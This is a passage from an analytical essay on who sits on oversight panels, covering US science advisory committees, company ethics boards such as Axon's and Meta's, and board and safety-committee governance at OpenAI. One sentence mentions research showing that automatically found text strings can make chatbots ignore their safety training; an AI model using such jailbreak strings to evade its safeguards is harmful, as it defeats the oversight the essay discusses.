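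### Grant holders at the EPA

The argument over who could serve on the EPA's advisory committees began in October 2017, when Scott Pruitt, the agency's administrator, issued a directive barring anyone who held an EPA grant. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies. Pruitt said that members of three panels had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years, and that people who depended on the agency's money could not advise it independently. Gage had raised a similar worry in 1977, and it is reasonable.

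The objections to the directive were stronger. The EPA awards research grants by competition, so a ban on grant holders removes many of the people who know most about pollution. A university scientist also keeps a grant whether the agency tightens a limit or relaxes it. Federal ethics rules had long allowed grant holders to serve, and a panel could ask members to step aside when it discussed their own research. Scientists with industry funding remained eligible, although a refinery has a much more direct interest in a pollution limit than a university. The directive would have looked more like a conflict-of-interest rule if it had covered industry funding as well as EPA grants.

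Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020:

- **February, New York:** Judge Denise Cote found that the agency had not adequately explained why it was abandoning its earlier view of grants. She struck down the ban in April.
- **March, Boston:** In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit revived a case that a trial judge had dismissed. It held that judges could review whether the directive broke the Advisory Committee Act's requirements on balance and undue influence.
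- **April, Washington:** In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, another appeals court also found the agency's explanation inadequate.

The EPA decided not to appeal Cote's ruling and dropped the ban in June. The cases had taken more than two years, and in that time the agency had filled many seats under the new rule. In two of the three rulings, the EPA lost because it had explained the ban poorly, so a later administrator with better reasons could try something similar.

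### The soot limit and two mass dismissals

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews national limits on common air pollutants. The EPA administrator can reject its advice but has to explain why. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded a panel of outside specialists that was helping the committee review the limit on fine particles, or soot. The following April the committee took the unusual step of telling him that it lacked some of the expertise it needed, and asked him to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one.

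Wheeler gave the committee a pool of consultants in place of the disbanded panel of specialists. The specialists met on their own in October 2019 and recommended a stricter limit. In December, most of the official committee advised keeping the existing limit, and the EPA did so a year later.

On 31 March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of this committee and of the Science Advisory Board, more than 40 people. He said he was restoring the panels' scientific integrity and invited the dismissed members to reapply. The court rulings had given some evidence of a problem, and so had GAO, which found in 2019 that the agency had skipped a step in choosing members of both panels. The files lacked the staff's written reasons for proposing those members. Some dismissed members sued, complaining that the new panels had nobody from industry, but a judge refused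 to stop the panels from working.

The new clean air committee supported a stricter soot limit, and in 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In January 2025, about a week after President Trump returned to office, the agency again dismissed all members of both panels and presented this as another fresh start.

The soot advice changed with the membership, but this doesn't prove that the members determined the limit. The administrators who replaced the panels had their own views about regulation and might have made the same decisions with any committee. With a sympathetic panel, though, they didn't have to explain why they were going against its advice.

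Regan had better grounds for dismissing members than his successors did, because the courts had found fault with the rule under which many members had joined. But he could have waited for their three-year terms to expire and filled the vacancies properly. By removing everyone, he made it easier for the next administration to treat mass dismissal as normal.

### Seventeen dismissals at the vaccine committee

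Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed the whole immunization committee on 9 June 2025. His main stated reason was that a history of conflicts of interest had turned it into a rubber stamp for vaccines. He pointed to a 1997 decision about RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. Four of the eight members who voted had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in 1999 after it caused bowel obstructions in some infants. He argued that removing every member would restore public trust.

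Kennedy's old examples of conflicts of interest were serious, but they were weak evidence against the committee members he dismissed. In *JAMA* in August 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported that the share of members declaring conflicts had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Kennedy could have removed individual members who had a disqualifying interest. Two of his replacements, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, also had relevant financial histories, having worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker.

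Kennedy also removed some medical organizations, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that review evidence for the committee. Several recommendations then changed, some without going through the committee.

| Date | Change | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy ordered an end to recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | None: he did not consult the old members |
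| June 2025 | No flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | New members voted for it |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccination became an individual decision instead of routine | New members voted for it |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination became an individual decision for infants whose mothers test negative | New members voted for it, 8 to 3 |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations fell from 17 to 11 | None |

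Kennedy's department bypassed the committee when making the largest change to the vaccine schedule, even though he had chosen its members himself. The president had asked for a schedule closer to those of other developed countries, and Jim O'Neill, then running the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), acted on the advice of three other senior health officials. He also cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. The government's lawyers said the aim was to increase uptake of widely accepted vaccines such as the one against measles. That aim was legitimate, but it didn't explain why the department left out the committee created to advise on vaccines.

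### A judge reviews the members

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and added a challenge to the new membership in November. Judge Murphy's ruling of 16 March 2026 is much more detailed than the usual decision about balance. Justice Department lawyers later attached it to their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026).

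Murphy relied on *Union of Concerned Scientists*, which binds federal judges in Massachusetts. It allows agencies to balance a panel's membership in many ways but requires courts to ask whether the balance is fair for the panel's function. He took that function from the committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed. Federal regulations also advised agencies to appoint members with relevant qualifications to technical committees. He then reviewed the members one by one.

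| Murphy's assessment | Members |
|---|---|
| No relevant vaccine experience in the record | Hillary Blackburn (pharmacist), Evelyn Griffin (obstetrician), Joseph Hibbeln (psychiatrist and neuroscientist), Kirk Milhoan (children's heart specialist), James Pagano (emergency doctor), Raymond Pollak (transplant surgeon) |
| Some relevant experience, but not enough | Retsef Levi (professor of operations management), Robert Malone (biochemist), Catherine Stein (epidemiologist) |
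| Meaningful vaccine experience | Four others |
| Assumed qualified, without a review | Two doctors appointed in February 2026 |

Murphy found vaccine experience in only four of the 13 members whose appointments the plaintiffs had challenged. His often-quoted figure of six therefore includes two members whom he did not examine.

Several of the others had impressive credentials in other fields. Pollak had published more than 120 papers, many presumably about transplants. Levi was a professor at MIT, but he had published only two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment. Malone had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy thought was too long ago to count as expertise for the committee's current work. Murphy called the new members "distinctly unqualified" for the job, though he accepted that many were experts in something else.

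Murphy's judgement of Stein seems harsh. She had studied tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for more than two decades, and a vaccine committee needs people who can tell a good epidemiological study from a bad one. He relied largely on short biographies from the committee's website and admitted that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience. The government could have supplied that evidence but did not.

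Murphy found further grounds in how the department chose the replacements. It had not published the usual notice seeking candidates and had ignored the committee's year-round application system. Even on the most generous reading, he found, it had chosen the first replacements in less than four months, compared with about two years under the old procedure. He did not decide whether Kennedy had unduly influenced the committee.

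Murphy suspended all 13 challenged appointments, the appointees' votes and the January schedule. He did not suspend the May 2025 order on COVID vaccines, because later decisions had probably overtaken it. He also refused to bar the committee from meeting, though with only two unsuspended members it could not form a quorum. He acknowledged that the plaintiffs' claim of irreparable harm was a "close call".

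### The government's appeal

The government's appeal, filed on 29 April, concerns only the 13 members (*Defendants Notice of Appeal*, 2026). It does not contest the suspension of the votes or of the January schedule, so the earlier vaccine schedule would remain in force even if the government won.

Woodward and Zorn argued that courts cannot review appointments to an advisory committee because they are not final decisions. The committee's recommendations take effect only when the CDC director adopts them, so any injury to doctors or patients comes from the director's decision. They said the earlier EPA case was different because Pruitt's written directive had excluded a whole class of scientists as soon as he issued it, whereas Kennedy had only made a series of appointments. They also objected that Murphy had suspended members he had not found unqualified, and warned that his method would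 lead to "judicial credentialing" of advisory committees across the government.

The last objection has some merit, because judges are generalists and can easily mistake an unfamiliar qualification for an irrelevant one when they compare résumés. But if courts could never look at individual members, an official could comply with the balance rule simply by asserting that the members were qualified. The government had proposed a narrower remedy, suspending only enough members to restore balance. That would have required Murphy to choose which members stayed, and he rejected it as an attempt to "select-by-veto" a different committee.

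To keep the committee under the Advisory Committee Act, the plaintiffs had to argue that it only gives advice and that the CDC director makes the decision. The government then used that argument to claim that the committee's membership could not have injured them.

In July the government filed its *Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Reply* (2026), supporting a renewed request to pause the rest of the case during the appeal. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, according to Raymond, the chief judge said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that it provided important protection for public health. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, scheduled for 21–23 October.

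The lawsuit has stopped an apparently unqualified committee from acting but has not led to a qualified replacement. Murphy's order did not restore the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed. It left him free to appoint better-qualified people, but the government feared that the court would block them too. The suspension has left the committee without a quorum, so it cannot recommend newly licensed vaccines, which may delay insurance coverage for them.

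### Staggered terms and the power to remove

Staggered terms are supposed to stop one administration from replacing a whole panel. Kennedy's department cited these terms as another reason for the dismissals. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members of the vaccine committee, 13 of them in 2024, so without the removals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. A new government can fairly complain when its predecessor fills most of the seats in its last year. But the delay also made the committee hard to capture, and it worked only as long as the health secretary chose to respect it.

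Longer terms did not protect members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research. According to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, members serve staggered six-year terms to avoid complete turnover. On 24 April 2026, all 22 received emails ending their appointments immediately. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reports the White House's explanation that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had raised doubts about whether members the Senate had not confirmed could exercise the board's powers. Congress had ended the confirmation requirement in 2012. The constitutional question was real, but the same objection would apply to any replacements appointed in the same way.

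The same difficulty arises with the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations Congress made binding on insurers. By law its members must be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". In June 2025 the Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the way they are appointed, partly because the health secretary could remove them at will and block their recommendations. American law thus seems to require more political control over panels that have more power. If the government wins the vaccine appeal on its main argument, courts will be unable to review who sits on purely advisory panels, so those panels will have little protection either. Congress could probably limit dismissals from advisory panels, since their members hold no government power, but it has not done so for the vaccine committee, the biosecurity board or either EPA panel.

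## Company panels of eminent outsiders, 2013–2022

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies only to panels that advise the US government. A company that sets up its own panel doesn't have to balance the membership, hold open meetings or justify dismissing a member. A company's board of directors has legal duties and can usually replace the chief executive, but it doesn't have to include anyone who understands the product.

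### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. She claimed that its machine could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In July 2011 she got a ten-minute appointment with George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. They talked for two and a half hours, and he joined her board that month. *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014) reports that nearly all the other outside directors came to the company through Shultz. They included the former cabinet secretaries Henry Kissinger and William Perry, two former senators, the retired admiral Gary Roughead and the retired general James Mattis.

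Holmes said she needed great strategists to change American health care. Such directors could presumably help her sell to the army, but they were poorly placed to judge a blood test. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology*, counts only two doctors among the 12 directors: the former senator Bill Frist, a heart-transplant surgeon, and William Foege, an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. Neither man's background was in laboratory medicine.

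In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal questioned the accuracy of Theranos's tests. Bloomberg's *Theranos board kept quiet* (2017) recounts directors' later testimony under oath about how little they had asked. Shultz had assumed that the company used its own technology: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Roughead knew that Theranos sometimes used other firms' machines, but he learned from the press how often. Even then he did not ask Holmes directly whether her system worked. Mattis testified at Holmes's fraud trial in 2021 that she was his only source of information about the devices (Ordonez, *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*, 2021).

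A lack of scientific knowledge explains only part of this. The US financial regulator alleged that the company's analyser could complete only a small number of tests and that Theranos ran most patients' samples on other manufacturers' machines (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). A director could have asked which machine had tested a patient's blood without knowing any chemistry. Mattis came close to asking this in 2013, when he pushed for a side-by-side comparison of Theranos devices with the ones already on navy ships. The comparison never took place, but he joined the board that year anyway.

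Some of the people who did notice the problem were junior staff who had used the machines and had little or no prestige. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker, distrusted the results and wrote to federal regulators. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who also worked at the company, testified that Holmes had made false claims to his grandfather.

The directors were not very independent either. Shultz had recruited most of them, and Holmes said she saw him at least once a week. Mattis received $150,000 a year and had put $85,000 of his savings into the company, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Secretary of Defense testifies in court to being duped*. The directors also had little power over Holmes. *Columnist Reveals Letter* (Keown, 2015) describes a 2013 share plan that would give her 100 votes for each of her shares. She kept majority control until she settled with the SEC in 2018. A board of pathologists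 could not have dismissed her, but pathologists might have refused to join without seeing data, or resigned publicly when they saw it.

When Theranos restructured its board in 2015, it moved Shultz, Kissinger and others to an advisory "board of counselors" and set up a separate medical board. The board of directors, which held legal authority over the company, was left with no doctors. Its five members were Holmes, her chief operating officer, Mattis, a construction executive and a lawyer.

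In April 2016, six months after the Wall Street Journal's articles about Theranos, the company added six people to its medical board. Five had been presidents or board members of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry. *Theranos Adds Startlingly Well-Qualified Medical Board* (Parloff, 2016) quotes an outside specialist who took the appointments as a sign that "something has fundamentally changed". By then federal inspectors had found that nearly 30 percent of the quality checks on the company's finger-prick tests had failed.

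The new advisers had looked at the technology, and their reactions differed. David Helfet, an orthopaedic surgeon who had advised Theranos since 2014 and co-chaired the board, said that the company had "done what people thought was impossible". Steven Spitalnik, who ran hospital laboratories at Columbia, found the technology promising but would not say whether it was ready for patients. He told a reporter that eight hours of looking at data was not enough to tell, according to KQED's *Theranos Turns to New Medical Advisers to Help Validate Technology*. But Theranos appointed him after it had already begun testing members of the public, and it eventually voided or corrected close to a million results, as MedCity News reported.

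### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions under its AI principles, such as the use of face recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) names eight members, who were to meet four times that year.

| Member | Position in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
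| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Privacy and behavioural economics |
| Bubacarr Bah | Researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences | Applied mathematics and data science |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, Bath | AI and psychology |
| William Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment | Diplomacy |
| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Language processing and machine learning |
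| Luciano Floridi | Professor, Oxford | Digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Drones and automation |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy |

Google did not publish its reasons for choosing the members of ATEAC. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) reports that staff later told her Google had wanted people who knew things it did not know in-house, came from varied backgrounds, and would criticize it bluntly but still listen and change their minds. These are sensible criteria for an advisory group, but Google could have defended them more easily if it had announced them with the members' names.

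Employees objected most strongly to James, whose foundation is a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition to remove her. Others objected to Gibbens because her company developed systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google staff had recently protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI to analyse drone footage. Acquisti withdrew within a week. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, which had never met.

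In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the philosopher Patrick Lin complained that the council looked like a list of "some important people we know" and had only one philosopher. Bryson answered that Google had not set up an ethics board, so it did not need a panel of ethicists. Lin's description fits the diplomat and the think-tank president better than the rest, since at least half of the members worked on AI or closely related technology. Acquisti, the privacy researcher, was probably the more serious loss for the council's first task, criticizing a draft policy on face recognition.

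The council's knowledge was never tested, but it clearly lacked power from the start. Members were unpaid and could only advise. Bryson, who had joined the council, expected the face recognition policy to take a whole day, at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them. She thought their criticism would have been well informed and useful, which is plausible, though as a member she was not a neutral judge. Google's employees, who had no seats on the council, changed the company's mind in little more than a week.

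### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. It appointed an AI ethics board in 2018, with members from computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy, as Police Magazine reported. The chair at the time of the later dispute was Barry Friedman, a law professor who had founded the Policing Project at New York University. Unlike Theranos's board and most company panels, Axon's board therefore had both people who understood the technology and people who understood how police would use it.

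The board lacked people whom the police had hurt. The NAACP and other civil rights organizations asked it to include survivors of police violence and mass incarceration, in a letter on the website of the digital rights group EFF. Survivors might have raised harms that neither officers nor professors had seen at first hand.

Axon took some of the board's advice. In 2019 it agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras, and it also followed advice about a tool for social media data, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Axon gave up a feature that some police forces would presumably have bought, so the board had influence, even if the company also had its own doubts.

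In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a proposal to put Tasers on drones and other robots. The board commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers make police use force more or less often, which found mixed evidence. The board also considered the safeguards Axon offered. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* reports that members worried about police using the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalized groups. The board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial.

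In May 2022, gunmen killed people at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other likely targets, alongside cameras that streamed live video. This went well beyond the trial that the board had rejected. Axon's operating principles required it to consult the board first, and in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged Rick not to go public" without that consultation.

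Nine members resigned on 6 June, from a board whose size accounts put at 11 to 13. Only eight had voted against the trial, so unless the membership had changed, at least one person who had been willing to try the drones also left. The resignations were therefore partly about Axon's broken promise. The nine wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had.

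Axon paused the project. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith had argued that the drones might save lives and that the public ought to discuss the idea. The public reaction and the resignations probably both influenced Axon. The board's members had relevant knowledge and were independent enough to resign, but they couldn't make Axon follow its own rules. Resigning together gave them more leverage than their vote had, but they could do it only once, and it removed most of the company's internal critics. The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a company that made drones for the military.

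### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave outsiders more power than the other companies did, over a much smaller set of decisions. Its Oversight Board rules on whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up. Mark Zuckerberg announced the idea in 2018, when Facebook faced anger over the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and over its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, says that it began "out of utter crisis" in an interview, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*

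Meta pays for the board through a trust, which it funds several years in advance. The trust finances a separate company, and the members have contracts with that company instead of with Meta. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and Meta cannot remove them. It did choose many of the first members, as one of them acknowledges in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Since April 2023 the board has chosen all new members itself. The biographies in the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* suggest this breakdown:

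| Main background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law, including human rights law | 13 | András Sajó, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Journalism and writing | 4 | Tawakkol Karman, winner of the Nobel Peace Prize |
| Politics, political science and communication | 3 | Helle Thorning-Schmidt, former prime minister of Denmark |

None of the 20 members has made a career in engineering, although one has a degree in it. Many are eminent, but they also have relevant expertise, because the board compares Meta's decisions with the company's own published standards and with international human rights law. A human rights judge is a domain expert in that work but would be a generalist on a panel deciding whether an AI model could help someone make a virus.

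The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. In one case, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had thought the video could stay up, and board members feared that Hun Sen might retaliate by blocking Facebook or the whole internet. Meta complied. The case is a clear example of a body overriding a company's decision even when doing so could harm the company.

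Such cases seem to be unusual. Yoshino says many of the rulings corrected obvious mistakes that nobody at Meta wanted to defend. He thinks the board has had more effect through its general policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but can reject. For example, after a case about an altered video of President Biden, the board recommended labels for manipulated media, and Meta adopted them.

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. The board itself estimates that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable figure, but it counts partial adoption the same as full adoption, and a small change the same as an expensive one.

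The founding member who wrote for Just Security is proud of the board but says it has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe, depends entirely on Meta for money, and makes recommendations that are not binding. The board's narrow remit is at least as serious a limit. When Meta retreated from much of its content moderation, this member publicly denounced the change, but the board had no power to stop it.

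Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside the company, says senior people at Meta who once wanted to get rid of it have come to accept it. The policy team likes the board because it does a lot of difficult thinking for them. Klonick and Yoshino regard this as a success, and it may well be one. But approval from the people under review is weak evidence of the board's independence, since it could also mean that the board rarely causes them much trouble.

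Before he joined, Yoshino worried that he might become a "heat shield" for Meta, a role close to that of a figurehead. He now says he has seen no sign of the board slowing down regulation, and points out that the European Union still passed its Digital Services Act. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the law's passage whether legislators would have been stricter without the board.

### Who should choose an AI ethics board

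In 2023 Schuett, Reuel and Carlier published an analysis of how AI companies could design ethics boards to reduce risks to society. They considered a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They reasoned mainly from corporate law and existing boards, including those at Google, Axon and Meta, and did not test whether any design had reduced risk.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier thought the choice of the first members was especially important, because a bad choice can destroy the board, as happened at Google. A company's directors can appoint the first members themselves, as Axon's did, or leave this to a special formation committee, as at Meta. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier often favoured a committee, because whoever chooses the members should have enough time and knowledge to do it. They also thought a board would be more independent if it appointed later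 members itself, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction.

A board that picks its own members may keep picking people similar to those it already has. Meta's Oversight Board has controlled its own recruitment since 2023, and 13 of its 20 members have law degrees. Reserving seats for particular kinds of expertise would reduce this problem without letting the company choose members again.

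They recommended that removing a board member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Members should not lose their seats over substantive decisions. Few US government science panels have that much protection.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expected most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also thought senior members would be useful, particularly on boards that can only give advice, because executives are more likely to take them seriously. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the work. They warned that a company might want celebrities mainly for public relations. Theranos shows the limits of seniority, because Shultz could get Holmes's attention every week but had no hard questions to ask her.

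Their analysis also describes a trade-off between information and independence. Employees on an internal board can learn what is going on from colleagues, but managers can dismiss them or close the board. Outsiders are harder to punish but depend more on what the company shows them. None of the external boards they examined seemed to require full-time work, and Axon's had only two official meetings a year. That may be enough time to comment on a policy, but it is very little time to find something the company has missed or hidden.

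They pointed out that a contract gives a board less power than it seems to, because a company that broke its promise to follow the board's decisions would typically have to pay compensation, but nobody could force it to obey. Special shares or rights in the company's charter are easier to enforce, and Anthropic has used special shares to let a trust elect some of its directors. They expected few companies to give up that much control.

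### The Oversight Board members' proposals for AI companies

In July 2026 two members of Meta's board recommended a similar institution for frontier AI. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call for independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they want:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
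- members from around the world
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

They also want the body to control its own membership, and to apply standards that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient.

These terms would have helped Axon's board a good deal. They would also have prevented Google from closing its council after nine days, or at least made that harder. But the list covers independence and power much more thoroughly than knowledge. Under it, overseers should be credible and representative, but none has to understand how AI models work. The founding member's proposals in Just Security are better here, because they would put engineers, behavioural scientists and public health specialists alongside the lawyers.

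Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Yoshino, raised the same difficulty. He said it is fairly easy to see that a post urging people to kill themselves should come down, but very hard to find overseers with the knowledge, time and resources to judge a company's largest AI decisions. Yoshino's reply dealt mainly with how many boards there should be. Human rights law gives the Oversight Board a common standard for judging speech, but that law would help less in deciding whether a safety test had missed a dangerous capability, which depends on technical evidence that the company usually holds.

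Yoshino would prefer several companies to pay for any new board from the start, because Meta's board never managed to recruit another platform. Rivals saw it as under Meta's control, and they could read its published decisions without joining. People at other platforms, including TikTok, had told Klonick more bluntly that their reputations were not bad enough to need a board. Yoshino suspects that AI companies will take the same view until they have a crisis of their own.

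## Boards and trusts at frontier AI companies, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders more legal power than Google, Axon or Meta gave their panels. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Each can replace directors who neglect the company's mission.

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Directors of an ordinary corporation have less freedom. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter gives directors more room to refuse, but it also lets them decide how to measure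 the public benefit, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The six-member board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company. One member, Ilya Sutskever, worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

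| Director | Position in November 2023 | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Business and technology investment |
| Greg Brockman (chair) | President | Software engineering and machine learning |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Machine learning and alignment |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Software and business |
| Helen Toner | Director at a Georgetown University security centre | AI policy and national security |
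| Tasha McCauley | Chief executive of GeoSim Systems | Technology business |

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who voted Altman out, knew far more about their company's product than the Theranos directors did about blood tests. Sutskever was one of the best-known machine-learning researchers in the world, so his prestige came from the field the board oversaw.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned four days after his firing, following the revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

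An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode is poor evidence on whether a board could stop a dangerous release, because no release was in dispute. It is better evidence that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce the dismissal if the staff would leave with him.

A paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that the directors hurt investors and defeated their own purpose, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. This describes the result fairly but seems too harsh as a judgement on the directors, because it would imply that a board should never dismiss a popular chief executive it does not trust.

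The first members of the replacement board were D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Board advisers interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) thought it needed people who understood AI, law and cybersecurity. One expected Summers and Taylor to "bring a sense of order", which is roughly what eminent directors can offer after a crisis. Another wanted the board to "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman". This might have reassured the staff, but it was an odd first task for a board meant to oversee him.

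OpenAI filled the gaps on its board within nine months. It added Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, in March 2024; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, in June; and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, in August. Altman also rejoined in March.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, soon after Sutskever and his co-leader on the long-term alignment team left, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. It had 90 days to review safety practices and make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees. In September OpenAI replaced it with a committee of four outside directors, chaired by Kolter.

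| Main knowledge | May 2024 | September 2024 | Added in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Jakub Pachocki | Zico Kolter | |
| Alignment and model safety | John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Aleksander Madry | | Paul Christiano |
| Security | Matt Knight | Paul Nakasone | |
| Law | Nicole Seligman | Nicole Seligman | |
| Business and software | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo | Adam D'Angelo | |

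The first committee knew more about AI than the second, but its five specialists all worked for Altman and would partly have been judging their own departments. The change to outside directors made the committee independent of management but removed most of that expertise.

The second committee still had relevant expertise. Kolter had helped show in 2023 that an automated search could find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. Nakasone's fame and his knowledge of computer security came from the same job, and that knowledge is clearly useful to a company whose models foreign governments might want to steal. Neither man was an alignment specialist, although Kolter's work was fairly close to the subject.

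According to heise's *OpenAI founds independent body*, the new committee could stop the release of a model over safety concerns, and its members had already reviewed the o1 model before its release. The article questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board, unlike the members of Meta's Oversight Board, who hold no other position at Meta. The objection has some merit, because directors are responsible for the company's success as well as its safety. But directors can also vote on whether to keep the chief executive and have a legal right to information, powers that Axon's ethics board lacked.

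### The attorneys general set conditions

OpenAI's plan to restructure gave state officials a chance to strengthen the committee. Because the non-profit was a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court if they thought it was giving up control of its assets improperly. In October 2025 they let the company become a public benefit corporation, with conditions.

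The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 percent stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The safety committee became a committee of the Foundation. Under the agreement with California, Stokel-Walker explains, it can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, listed further terms:

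- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.

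The last term only slightly addressed the overlap between the two boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She still worried about the directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet the two-director requirement about a month before the deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the safety committee, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. He later founded the Alignment Research Center,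 a non-profit, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

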